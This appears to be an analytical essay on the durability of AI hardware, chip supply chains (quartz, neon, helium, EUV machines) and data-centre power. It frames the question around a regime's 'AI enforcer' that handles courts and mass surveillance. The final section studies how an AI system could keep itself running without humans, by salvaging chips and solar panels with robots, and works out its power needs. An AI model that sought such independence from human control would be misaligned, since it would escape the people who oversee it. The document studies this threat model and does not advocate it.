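Cars need chips that last over 15 years, according to *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, but most cars are parked most of the time. A car driven for ninety minutes a day is switched on for about 8,200 hours in 15 years, which is less than a year of continuous use. The review warns that self-driving systems use their chips more heavily.

Industrial hardware is a closer match for a data centre. Nvidia sells an AI module for robots and vehicles, the Jetson AGX Orin, in a standard and an industrial version. Nvidia's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* lists an operating life of five years and a top speed of 275 trillion operations a second for the standard version, and ten years (or 87,000 hours at 85 °C) and 248 trillion for the industrial one. Callaghan (2026), of the hardware company Connect Tech, says both use the same chip. Doubling the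 rated life therefore meant giving up about 10% of the speed and adding tougher construction and extra error correction in the memory.

A rated life also assumes a pattern of use. NVIDIA's *IGX Orin Product Specifications* (2024) rates the industrial version of a related board for 87,000 hours but only 120 power cycles, or one a month for ten years. The medical version is rated for 2,500 power cycles but only 12,000 hours. Running the industrial board without stopping would use up its rated hours in about ten years. The board might well work for much longer, but Nvidia doesn't promise that it will.

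Spacecraft builders accept slow, expensive chips because they can't repair the hardware. The GR740 took from 2009 to 2021 to go from first design to qualified flight parts. BAE Systems' *Space Microchips Achieve Crucial Certification to Prove Mission Worthiness* (2015) reports that the company spent three years qualifying its 45-nanometre space chips, but the stress tests lasted 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or seven months at most.

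BAE Systems reports that its more than 1,000 computers in space have run for a combined total of over 10,000 years. That averages about ten years each, which is good evidence that few fail early but only weak evidence that they would last 40 years. These chips are also expensive partly because they are protected against radiation, and a regime using them on the ground would not need most of that protection.

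The most extreme durability comes from silicon carbide, which NASA's Glenn Research Center uses to make circuits for Venus. The planet's surface is about 460 °C, and the longest-lived lander there, the Soviet Venera 13, survived for 2 hours and 7 minutes, according to Live Science's *'Extreme' transistor can withstand heat of 1000-plus F*. The NASA circuits' transistors have no insulating oxide under the gate, so they avoid one of the main causes of wear in ordinary silicon. *Yearlong 500 °C Operational Demonstration of Up-Scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits* reports that some of these circuits ran stably for a full year (8,760 hours) at 500 °C in air.

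Neudeck (2024), of NASA Glenn, points out that research groups have for decades reported transistors working above 450 °C, but mostly without long-term tests. Glenn's year-long test of silicon carbide chips with 175 or more transistors is a rare exception. An H100 has about 450 million times as many transistors. Silicon carbide might therefore suit a simple controller for a power supply or a cooling pump, but nobody is close to building an accelerator from it.

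### How much slower would the machines be?

The RAD5545 board and the industrial Jetson module give a rough idea of the drawbacks of using old technology. The RAD5545 uses a 45-nanometre process, according to an earlier BAE Systems brochure. The Jetson is less powerful than a data-centre GPU, but it is an AI accelerator with a published lifetime.

| | RAD5545 board | Jetson AGX Orin Industrial |
|---|---|---|
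| Peak operations per second | 5.6 billion | 248 trillion |
| Maximum power | 35 W | 75 W |
| Memory | 4 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.4 GB/s | about 205 GB/s |

Callaghan notes that Nvidia's speed for the standard module is a "sparse" figure, which counts calculations that the chip skips because a weight is zero. For an ordinary model, it is safer to halve such figures, which gives 124 trillion calculations per second for the industrial module. Matching that would take about 22,000 RAD5545 boards and 775 kilowatts, ten thousand times the power the module uses.

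A regime would care more about particular jobs. Suppose it runs Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, and stores each weight in one byte. The model processes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 16 billion in total. The table assumes a country of ten million people, 10,000 tokens per court case, machines that always run at their peak, and boards that exchange data with no overhead.

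| Job | RAD5545 boards | Jetson modules |
|---|---|---|
| Write one answer at 10 tokens a second | 29 (1 kW) | 1 (75 W) |
| Judge one case per person per year | 9,100 (320 kW) | 1 (75 W) |
| Read 10,000 tokens per person per day | 3.3 million (116 MW) | 150 (11 kW) |

Real machines would run well below their peak speeds, so all these numbers are too low, perhaps by several times. Llama 3 8B is also a small model, and one with a hundred times as many weights would need about a hundred times as much hardware. Even so, the table suggests that a court could run on space computers, but that using them for mass surveillance would be prohibitively expensive.

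The gap is smallest for the single answer because the Jetson has to read all eight gigabytes of weights from memory for each new token, which leaves its arithmetic circuits mostly idle. When it handles many texts together, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, so the gap reflects its full advantage in arithmetic.

Newer space chips are reducing the penalty. The GR740 runs at 250 MHz and uses under 3 watts, according to Frontgrade Gaisler's *GR740 Product Brief* (2024). Its 28-nanometre successor should be about twelve times as fast on a standard benchmark and use about 10 watts, based on figures in Frontgrade Gaisler's *GR765* (2025). NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that a new space processor built by Microchip is running at 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. But a chip 500 times as fast as a RAD5545 would still have only about 2% of the Jetson's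 speed.

Most of this gap comes from the kind of chip rather than the age of the manufacturing process. The RAD5545 is a general-purpose processor, with few circuits for the simple arithmetic that AI needs. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip that went into service in 2015, could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 40 watts. Suppose a regime built something similar, halved its clock speed to make it last, ran three copies and took the majority result. Each trio would do 46 trillion checked operations a second and, even if the slower clock saved no power, would need 120 watts, or about four times as much electricity per operation as the Jetson. Reading everyone's messages would then take about 1,200 chips and 48 kilowatts.

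Those chips would write single answers slowly because the first TPU had slow memory. A 65-nanometre version would also use more electricity, and nobody has shown that such a chip would last fifty years. But the estimate suggests that a purpose-built accelerator could give up a lot of speed for durability and still be useful.

### Would an AI enforcer accept slow hardware?

An AI enforcer with fixed rules might need far less computing than an AI company does. It wouldn't have to train a better model every year or answer millions of customers within seconds. It could use simple programs to pick out suspicious messages and run the large model only on the difficult ones.

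Relying on slow, long-lasting hardware works only if nobody else has much faster machines. A single H100 can do about as many operations a second as 180,000 RAD5545 boards, or 22 sets of three long-life TPUs. Opponents with a few racks of smuggled GPUs could run larger models than the regime's own and use them to look for weaknesses in its computers or its police. A foreign rival could have millions of such chips.

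The surveillance estimate also assumes that people write at human speed. If they could use AI, one Jetson module running the same model could in principle generate up to 7,750 tokens a second, and the enforcer would need as much computing to read them all as the module used to write them. The enforcer's computing capacity would therefore have to grow with that of its subjects. A regime that chose slow hardware would have to keep fast hardware away from everyone else, which it could hardly do unless it controlled the whole world.

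### A mature fab is still a fab

Mature nodes would make chip supply easier to sustain. A 65-nanometre fab doesn't need ASML's EUV machines, and more companies, in more countries, know how to run one. STMicroelectronics has frozen its 65-nanometre space process so that the chips stay the same from year to year. It guarantees supply for at least ten years, which is only half the chips' rated life.

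When BAE introduced its design, it relied on a fab owned by IBM. IBM left chip manufacturing in 2015 and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its factories. A regime could forbid its own fab to close, but the fab would still need its suppliers and skilled staff. If the chips lasted forty years instead of ten, the regime could make a quarter as many each year, but it would still need every step of the manufacturing process.

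## What does it take to make a replacement chip?

Making one accelerator takes more than half a year and involves factories in several countries. The process starts with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen.

### From quartz to a blank wafer

Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 98% pure. Chemical plants turn this into a gas, distil it and extract solid silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. A wafer maker melts the silicon at more than 1,400 °C, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it upwards. The silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal that can be two metres long. Saws slice the crystal into wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and machines polish them almost perfectly flat. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers.

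Silicon can be made from fairly ordinary quartz, but the crucible that holds the molten silicon requires a rare, high-purity kind. The melt slowly dissolves the crucible wall, so impurities in the wall can end up in the crystal. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, Goodin's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey, defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities. The best grades have less than 10. The investment firm Konvoy says a crucible lasts only 300 to 400 hours, so wafer makers constantly need more of this quartz.

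### Printing the circuit

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A leading-edge chip needs around 80 masks, and a full set costs more than $10 million. The design files are easy to copy, but a fab needs the physical masks to print the chip. If the masks break, someone with a mask-writing machine has to make new ones.

The fab builds the chip layer by layer. One machine deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically when light hits it. A scanner projects a reduced image of the mask onto the photoresist. A developer then washes away part of the photoresist, and a plasma etches the uncovered film. The fab removes the remaining photoresist, cleans and inspects the wafer, and starts the next layer.

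Processing a leading-edge wafer takes more than 1,000 steps over three to four months. Epoch AI estimates that another 16 weeks pass between making the logic dies and shipping the accelerators. The whole process therefore takes about seven months.

With so many steps, each has to work almost every time. If every step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of wafers would get through 1,000 steps without a fault. At 99.99%, about 90% would. Dust and other small flaws also spoil individual dies, and a simple formula gives the share that escape:

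Y = exp(−AD)

If defects are scattered at random, the share of dies with no defect is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Nvidia's H100 has a die of 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a good result for a leading-edge fab, 44% of such dies have no defect. At 0.5, fewer than 2% have none, compared with 61% of dies measuring one square centimetre. Nvidia can sell many imperfect H100 dies because they have spare computing units. A regime with a badly run fab could still get working chips by making them small, though passing data between small chips would be somewhat slower than passing it within a large one.

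### Memory, packaging and test

To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers etch thousands of tiny holes through memory chips and fill the holes with copper. They grind the chips thinner than a human hair and stack 8 to 16 of them.

A packaging plant mounts the memory stacks beside the logic die on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. It then attaches the interposer to a substrate, a small, dense circuit board. Glass cloth in the substrate limits how much it expands as the chip heats up. Engineers test the memory and logic before assembly because one bad part can ruin the whole package. They also test the finished accelerator before it goes into a server.

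### Where the chain narrows

Only a few companies can do some of this work:

| What the accelerator needs | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC has about 90% |
| EUV machines | ASML | No other supplier |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | No other supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all from these three |
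| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC does most of it |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Mostly Japanese companies |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo | Nittobo makes most of it |

The EUV machine is the hardest item to replace. Its light source fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, producing a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. The blogger dnhkng reports in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML spent 17 years and over €6 billion developing the technology and relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Each machine costs $180–380 million.

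According to the same essay, a leading-edge fab costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with TSMC's project in Arizona. In 2025 the company announced a total of $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre there. Its first Arizona fab took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production.

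### The quartz mines after Hurricane Helene

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene dropped more than two feet of rain on Spruce Pine, a small North Carolina town where Sibelco and The Quartz Corp produce high-purity quartz. The storm cut power lines and washed out roads. Brumfiel, Neuman and Domonoske (2024), in *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene*, warned that the damage could severely disrupt the supply of microchips and solar panels.

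Both mines closed on 26 September and began to reopen about two weeks later, according to PBS NC's *How Hurricane Helene Impacted the Tech Industry*. Sibelco resumed shipments as it restarted production. The Quartz Corp had large stocks of raw material at its purification plant in Norway, and its customers held stocks too. The company expected no critical shortage in the short or medium term (The Quartz Corp, 2024). S&P Global had also judged in *Hurricane Helene* that existing stocks would cover a two-week closure.

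Sources disagree about how much of the world's supply of this quartz comes from the Spruce Pine mines. PBS NC says virtually all of it does, while S&P Global says over 70%. Goodin lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other sources of high-purity quartz, though not necessarily of the best grades. In April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons, but early tests found 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with less than 10 in Spruce Pine's quartz.

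Less pure quartz also works, but the process is slower and more expensive, according to PBS NC. Another substitute is cultured quartz, which companies grow in factories. Goodin puts its price at about $200 a kilogram, roughly 17 times that of the most expensive high-purity quartz.

The price of cultured quartz would matter little to a regime. If a crucible needs 60 kilograms of quartz and produces a thousand wafers, cultured quartz would cost $12 per wafer, while a finished leading-edge wafer sells for more than $10,000. Getting enough of it is the bigger problem. The United States imported about 70 tonnes of cultured quartz in 2025, and American companies sold or used roughly 100,000 tonnes of high-purity quartz. But chips account for only a minority of the demand for high-purity quartz. According to Konvoy, solar-panel makers account for nearly all of China's consumption of high-purity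 silica sand, and China used 63% of the world total in 2024.

### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

Neon makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print all but the finest layers of a chip. According to dnhkng, Ukraine supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon before 2022. Ukraine's two main producers, in Mariupol and Odesa, stopped operating within weeks of Russia's invasion, and neon prices rose several-fold.

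Russia had occupied Mariupol, so chipmakers could not wait for the neon plant there to reopen. They drew on their stocks while other producers expanded. Steelworks can collect crude neon when they separate oxygen from air, so a country with a steel industry mainly needs equipment to purify it. In October 2022 SK Hynix said South Korean neon already covered 40% of its needs, and it aimed to reach 100% by 2024.

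No major chipmaker had to stop production for lack of neon. The industry had been preparing since 2014, when Russia's seizure of Crimea first pushed up the price. Laser makers had found ways to use less gas and recycle it.

### Helium from Qatar

The helium shortage of 2026 has lasted much longer than the quartz mines' closure. Before the war with Iran, Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas. In *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, Chan (2026) reports that Iranian drone attacks led the state gas company to halt production on 2 March. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium.

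During etching, fabs blow helium across the back of each wafer to carry away heat and keep the temperature even. A South Korean professor of semiconductor devices told Chan that helium has no viable replacement in current manufacturing processes. Neon could work, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much.

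The biggest chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium there. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

Helium is also hard to store for long. Producers ship it as a very cold liquid in insulated containers that hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East in March. By April, some customers had learned they would get only half their normal supply, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). A helium consultant told Axios that suppliers would put chipmakers and hospitals first, and that other sources could eventually make up more than half the loss.

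A stock lasts longer if some supplies still arrive. If S is the stock, u the monthly use and r the monthly deliveries, it lasts:

T = S / (u − r)

Suppose a South Korean chipmaker held three months' stock of helium and lost 65% of its deliveries. The stock would last 4.6 months. If the company replaced half of the lost deliveries, the stock would last about nine months, which would give it time to find more suppliers or redesign its equipment to use less helium.

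Some governments made the shortage worse for other countries by restricting exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). China followed with a temporary export ban on 10 July, which Hsiao took as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last (*China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026), and spot prices had tripled by October (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*, 2026). But only about 2% of helium sales normally take place on the spot market, and chipmakers could pay more because helium is a small part of a chip's cost.

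Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by mid-July the three countries were each buying more of their helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else. At the end of the month, Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that there was no broad disruption to chip production in these countries, but warned that they now relied heavily on a different supplier.

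In November about 30% of the world's supply was still cut off. A chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

The lasting damage may be much smaller than the current loss. In March the Qatari company said that damage from further strikes would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. That is about 4% of world supply:

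0.14 × 0.30 = 0.042

On that estimate, most of Qatar's helium could return once production restarted and ships could use the strait. The United States finished selling its federal helium system in 2024, so it had no national reserve that might have eased the shortage.

### A fab wears out too

A regime that secured every material would still have to maintain the fab. The plasma that etches wafers also erodes the inside of the chamber, including the ring around the wafer and the plate that lets in the gas. Technicians replace many of these parts after weeks or months. Polishing pads can wear out in days, and vacuum pumps clog with waste from the process. In an EUV machine, tin from the droplets that produce the light gradually dirties the mirror that collects it.

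Lasers need new parts as well. A deep-ultraviolet laser can fire 6,000 pulses a second. At that rate, a gas chamber that lasts 60 billion pulses would need replacing after about 116 days of continuous firing.

Toolmakers keep field engineers at or near large fabs to do much of this work. Specialists elsewhere study data from the machines and advise the engineers. In 2024 ASML earned €6.5 billion, or 23% of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already installed.

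If the engineers and parts stopped coming, as can happen when a government bans servicing, the fab would probably keep running at first. Its staff would use up their spares and then strip some machines to repair others. Measurements would drift, and more dies would have defects. A fab has several machines of most kinds, so losing one only reduces its output until the last of a kind fails, which stops production of every chip that needs it.

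Local workshops could learn to make seals, quartz rings and some pump parts, but they could hardly make the mirrors for an EUV machine, whose surfaces have to be smooth to within the width of an atom. Nobody knows how long an EUV machine would last without ASML's support, because no fab has had to go many years without it.

Older machines last well with regular service. ASML says about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Repairs after an accident can also be quick if suppliers help. After a fire damaged one of its fabs in March 2021, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas restarted production within a month and regained its previous output in just over three months, partly because toolmakers and customers helped it replace the damaged equipment.

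### Is a concentrated industry a fragile one?

Truthdig's spring 2026 opinion piece *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* calls the AI supply chain "a hyper-fragile system of critical choke points". It quotes a former Oracle executive who argues that the whole chain fails when one component becomes unavailable. The article's main example is helium.

So far, the helium shortage is evidence against that claim. Eight months after Qatar stopped production, chipmakers had paid more and changed suppliers, but there were no reports of fabs closing. Truthdig describes the supply chains as having "no contingency" but says in the same sentence that helium stocks were high. Neon and quartz show the same thing on a smaller scale. A shortage stops production only if it outlasts the stocks and the time companies need to find a substitute or another supplier.

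These cases are less reassuring about machines, because a chipmaker can buy helium from Texas instead of Qatar but can't buy an EUV machine from anyone except ASML. New fabs don't remove that dependence. TSMC's Arizona fab protects customers against an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, but it also uses ASML's EUV machines and depends on many of the same suppliers as the fabs in Taiwan.

Several shortages at once would also be harder to manage. The South Korean government has listed 14 chipmaking materials that are especially vulnerable to the war. In 2024 and 2026, most of the world's industry was still working and could help cover the shortages. An isolated regime might have no such help. A regime that ruled the whole world would control every mine and gas field, but after a disaster it would have no outside supplier.

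Some materials are also easier to stockpile than others. Quartz keeps indefinitely, and neon keeps for many years in a sealed cylinder. Liquid helium boils away, although a regime could store the gas underground or under pressure. Photoresist usually spoils within about a year, so the regime would need a working chemical plant to supply it.

The quantities would be small. A regime with a million accelerators that last ten years on average would have to replace 100,000 a year. About 63 dies the size of an H100's fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 44% about 28 of them are perfect. The regime would therefore need around 3,600 wafers a year:

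100,000 / 28 ≈ 3,600

A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month could produce the replacement chips in less than six days. But the regime would need the whole fab, because even a small output requires a complete EUV machine. It could run the fab for one month every five years and store the chips, but the staff would get little practice and the photoresist would spoil between runs.

dnhkng argues that a supplier such as a photoresist maker also depends on customers in cars, consumer electronics and medical devices, and that if those markets collapsed, it would close the product line rather than shrink it to serve only AI chips. This assumes that the company has to make a profit. A regime could keep the company open at a loss, but it would have to do the same for hundreds of other specialised suppliers and would need to know which ones mattered before they closed.

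### What a mature fab would save

Using an older process node avoids some of the worst bottlenecks in the supply chain. The figures below are approximate and assume that the mature fab uses a 65-nanometre process.

| | Leading-edge fab | Mature fab |
|---|---|---|
| Finest lithography | EUV, from ASML only | Deep ultraviolet, from ASML or Nikon |
| Masks per chip | About 80 | 30 to 40 |
| Steps per wafer | More than 1,000 | Several hundred |
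| Time in the fab | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Cost of a new fab | $20–40 billion | Several billion dollars |

A mature fab is also easier to equip and repair. Companies trade used machines and parts for older nodes, and independent firms service the machines. Older processes also have fewer steps, so each step can fail slightly more often for the same overall yield. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, 67% of wafers would get through 400 steps, compared with 37% for 1,000 steps.

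The regime could avoid more bottlenecks by designing a simpler accelerator. A chip that used ordinary memory on a circuit board would need neither stacked memory nor an interposer. Like Google's first TPU, it would be slow to generate a single answer.

The savings in materials are smaller. Both kinds of fab need pure wafers, and therefore quartz crucibles, and both use helium for etching. A mature fab depends even more on neon because it prints all of its finest layers with deep-ultraviolet lasers. Its photoresist also has a limited shelf life.

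## How long would power and cooling last without people?

A regime with a warehouse full of spare chips would still need electricity to run them. Most data centres draw power from the public grid, and transformers lower its voltage in several stages before it reaches the servers. On the way, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). If the grid fails, the UPS batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start up. Air or liquid coolant carries heat away from the chips, and chillers (large refrigeration machines) or cooling towers release it outdoors.

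If the people who run the power and cooling systems left, the grid and fuel deliveries would probably stop within hours or days. Engines and cooling equipment might last weeks or months, batteries and inverters years, and transformers and solar panels decades.

### Hours to days: the grid and its fuel

A grid has to match supply to demand every second. Automatic controls make most of the small adjustments, but people decide which power stations to run and how to route power around a broken line. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room failed, and the staff didn't notice. Within an hour and a half, three of the utility's high-voltage lines had sagged into trees and switched off. About two hours after the alarms failed, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The afternoon was hot and a local power station had already broken down, so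 an unattended grid might last longer in mild weather.

A grid control room doesn't need many people. In 2020, New York's grid operator had a few dozen staff live on site for weeks to keep them from catching COVID-19. But they still relied on line crews, power station workers and fuel suppliers outside.

Nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, so a lack of staff would stop them long before a lack of fuel. US rules require four licensed operators, two of them senior, on every shift at a plant with one running reactor. Plants can typically fall below that minimum for no more than two hours, to cover an unexpected absence. A reactor can shut itself down automatically, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down within days after a tsunami cut off the power for their cooling. Hydroelectric plants would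 be much better suited to running with few workers, since they need no fuel deliveries and many already run with nobody on site.

A data centre's own generators could not keep it running for long. A gigawatt of computing equipment uses about 27 million kilowatt-hours a day, including the 14% Epoch AI adds for cooling and other overheads. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about seven million litres a day, or 200 road tankers. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires only 12 hours of fuel on site.

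### Weeks to months: engines and cooling

Generators also break down, however much fuel they have. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, give a mean time to failure (MTTF) for each common source of backup power. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that a source runs for a time t without failing is exp(−t/MTTF):

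| Source | MTTF | Runs for two weeks | Runs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator | 1,100 hours | 74% | Under 0.1% |
| Large gas turbine | 3,250 hours | 90% | 7% |
| Wind turbine | 7,540 hours | 96% | 31% |
| Solar, one central inverter | 13,500 hours | 98% | 52% |
| Solar, several inverters | 300,000 hours | 99.9% | 97% |

An inverter turns direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid and most equipment use. Marqusee and Stringer compiled these figures for outages of up to two weeks and assumed good maintenance, so the last column is too optimistic for machines that nobody services. A diesel engine typically needs an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, or about every 10 to 21 days if it runs continuously. Makers of large gas turbines usually recommend inspecting the combustion parts after about 8,000 hours, or eleven months of continuous running.

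Another analysis, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, gives a single well-maintained generator an 80% chance of lasting two weeks. Connecting generators helps far more than improving each one. In *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems*, a network of generators that shared the load had at least a 93% chance of powering every building on a site for two weeks. The chance was at most 20% with separate generators for each building.

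Cooling can fail faster than anything else on the site, because an AI server overheats and shuts down within minutes if its coolant stops flowing. The pumps are fairly durable, and Turyshev assumed in a maintenance budget that only 4% of them fail each year. Water is a more immediate problem for data centres that use cooling towers, which work by evaporation. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way takes about 36,000 tonnes of water a day, and the minerals in it stay behind. Automatic equipment can flush out the mineral-rich water and add chemicals against scale and bacteria, but somebody has to refill the chemical tanks, typically every few weeks. Once the chemicals run out, scale and slime build up on the surfaces that carry the heat away. Data centres that circulate the same liquid in a closed loop avoid most of this, although their filters still clog.

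These estimates come from maintenance schedules rather than from an experiment, and a different design could last much longer. Microsoft's underwater data centre used cold seawater for cooling and ran for two years without a visit, though its electricity came by cable from the shore.

### Years to decades: batteries, inverters and transformers

Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, fit Weibull distributions to published lifetimes for electrical equipment. These distributions imply that half of data centre UPS units fail within about 9 years, half of solar inverters within 15 to 24, and half of transformers within 39 to 46. The lower figure in each range assumes harsher conditions.

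On the more favourable figures, 1.5% of electrical transformers have failed by the age of 20, 31% by 40 and 91% by 60. A regime that inherited a fairly new set could need few replacements for a generation, but would then need a great many over the next few decades.

The power lines between the transformers need attention much sooner. Trees can grow into them within a few years, and contact with trees started the 2003 blackout. An AI enforcer that had to keep running for decades with few workers would therefore be better off beside its own power station than at the end of a long line.

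### Damage from swinging loads

AI computing can wear out its own power supply much faster than these lifetimes suggest. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, and almost all said the strain was evident. The main cause is training new models, when hundreds of thousands of GPUs work in step. They all draw full power while calculating and much less while waiting for data from each other. The head of one power company told Malik that half the load of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds. Another executive said demand can briefly rise to 50% above what the site was designed for.

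Batteries absorb some of these swings, but operators have sometimes had to replace them within months or even weeks. Several people described broken cranks in small gas engines, and one said turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The head of a British hydrogen company reported cracked turbines at much smaller sites. Worn parts can also cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors and may destroy chips. A data-centre financier said some centres were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 lost days a year.

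Many of these people were anonymous, and nobody gave a count of failed machines, so the article is good evidence that the damage happens but not of how common it is. The problem was serious enough that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, issued a rare level-three alert in 2026 requiring large data centres to respond. The corporation has repeatedly warned that data centres are among the greatest risks to the grid's stability. A power-quality expert at Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, told Malik that utilities also worry about the swings damaging equipment elsewhere on the network.

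Operators can smooth the load with more batteries and flywheels, or by running dummy calculations on the GPUs while they wait, which wastes electricity. An AI enforcer that only ran a finished model would probably cause smaller fluctuations, because its copies would handle separate requests and wouldn't need to start and stop together. Training a successor would bring back the larger fluctuations.

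### How long it takes to replace a transformer or turbine

In 2010 a large transformer took 5 to 16 months to arrive, according to US government figures in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one American factory was quoting five, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study for the industry group American Clean Power, put the wait at two to three years. It was still over two years in November 2026, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026), and pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for the largest units.

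Gas turbines take even longer to arrive. In July 2026, the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders for 116 gigawatts of turbines and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). An executive at its competitor Mitsubishi Power said delivery times across the industry had reached five years (S&P Global, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*).

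Much of this wait is due to a backlog of orders. The 2010 figures better indicate how long a factory needs when it isn't overwhelmed. A regime that controlled the factory could put its own orders first, but one under embargo might not be able to place an order at all. Even the United States made only 20% of the large transformers it needed in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*, and Tuddenham notes that only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores.

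Spare transformers would guard against failures, but they are hard to stock. According to the US energy research agency ARPA-E (2026), manufacturers make an average of only 1.3 large transformers to each design, so a spare for one site may not fit another, and the biggest weigh about 400 tons. GAO found that the cost of buying and moving spares stops some utilities from keeping them. Recycling the core steel from old transformers is also difficult, because ordinary remelting destroys the crystal structure that gives the steel its magnetic properties (Yao and Dvorkin).

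Their forecast also gives some idea of what a partial embargo would do. If electricity demand grows quickly, they expect the United States to be 14.5% short of the transformers it needs in 2030. Cutting material supplies from less predictable trading partners by 70% raises the shortfall to 25%. The model leaves out prices, stockpiles and substitute materials, so a real economy would probably adapt better than this. But it also leaves out the factories' own limits, which could make the shortage worse.

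### Could an AI system live on solar panels?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how quickly AI systems would lose power if humans disappeared. Some argue that the grid would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months, so AI could not survive without people until it had automated most of the economy. Others imagine a human-level AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The AI could use the robots to salvage more chips and panels from empty houses, and run another copy of itself on each chip. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could rewire them to work without it, using car batteries and common parts.

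The two sides disagree more about computing than about electricity. A grid failure wouldn't stop a machine that doesn't use the grid, and a defender of the first view has conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, slowly and painfully. But if the first AI capable of rebuilding them needs a large data centre, a few salvaged solar panels won't power it.

The requirements for a single server are easy to estimate. One with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and electrical losses might bring that to 12. Running day and night, it uses 288 kilowatt-hours a day. Say that it stands in a sunny desert that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day in the worst month, and that 80% of the panels' output reaches the equipment. The panels then need a rated power of:

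288 / (5 × 0.8) = 72 kW

Panels lose roughly 0.5% of their output a year, or 14% over 30 years, so the owner should start with 84 kilowatts. That is about 190 panels, covering 400 square metres. To get through two days without sun, using only 80% of the battery's charge and allowing for a 20% loss of capacity with age, the battery needs to hold:

2 × 288 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 900 kWh

This would fit in part of a shipping container. The table gives the parts needed over 30 years, using Yao and Dvorkin's figures for the inverters and the estimate that 4% of GPUs fail each year. The other lifetimes are assumptions.

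| Part | Lifetime | Replacements in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 190 solar panels | 30 years or more | A few broken panels |
| 900 kWh of batteries | 12 years | Two full sets |
| Inverters | 15–24 years | One set |
| Fans and pumps | 7 years | Four sets |
| Eight GPUs | 4% fail each year | About ten GPUs, more if they wear out |

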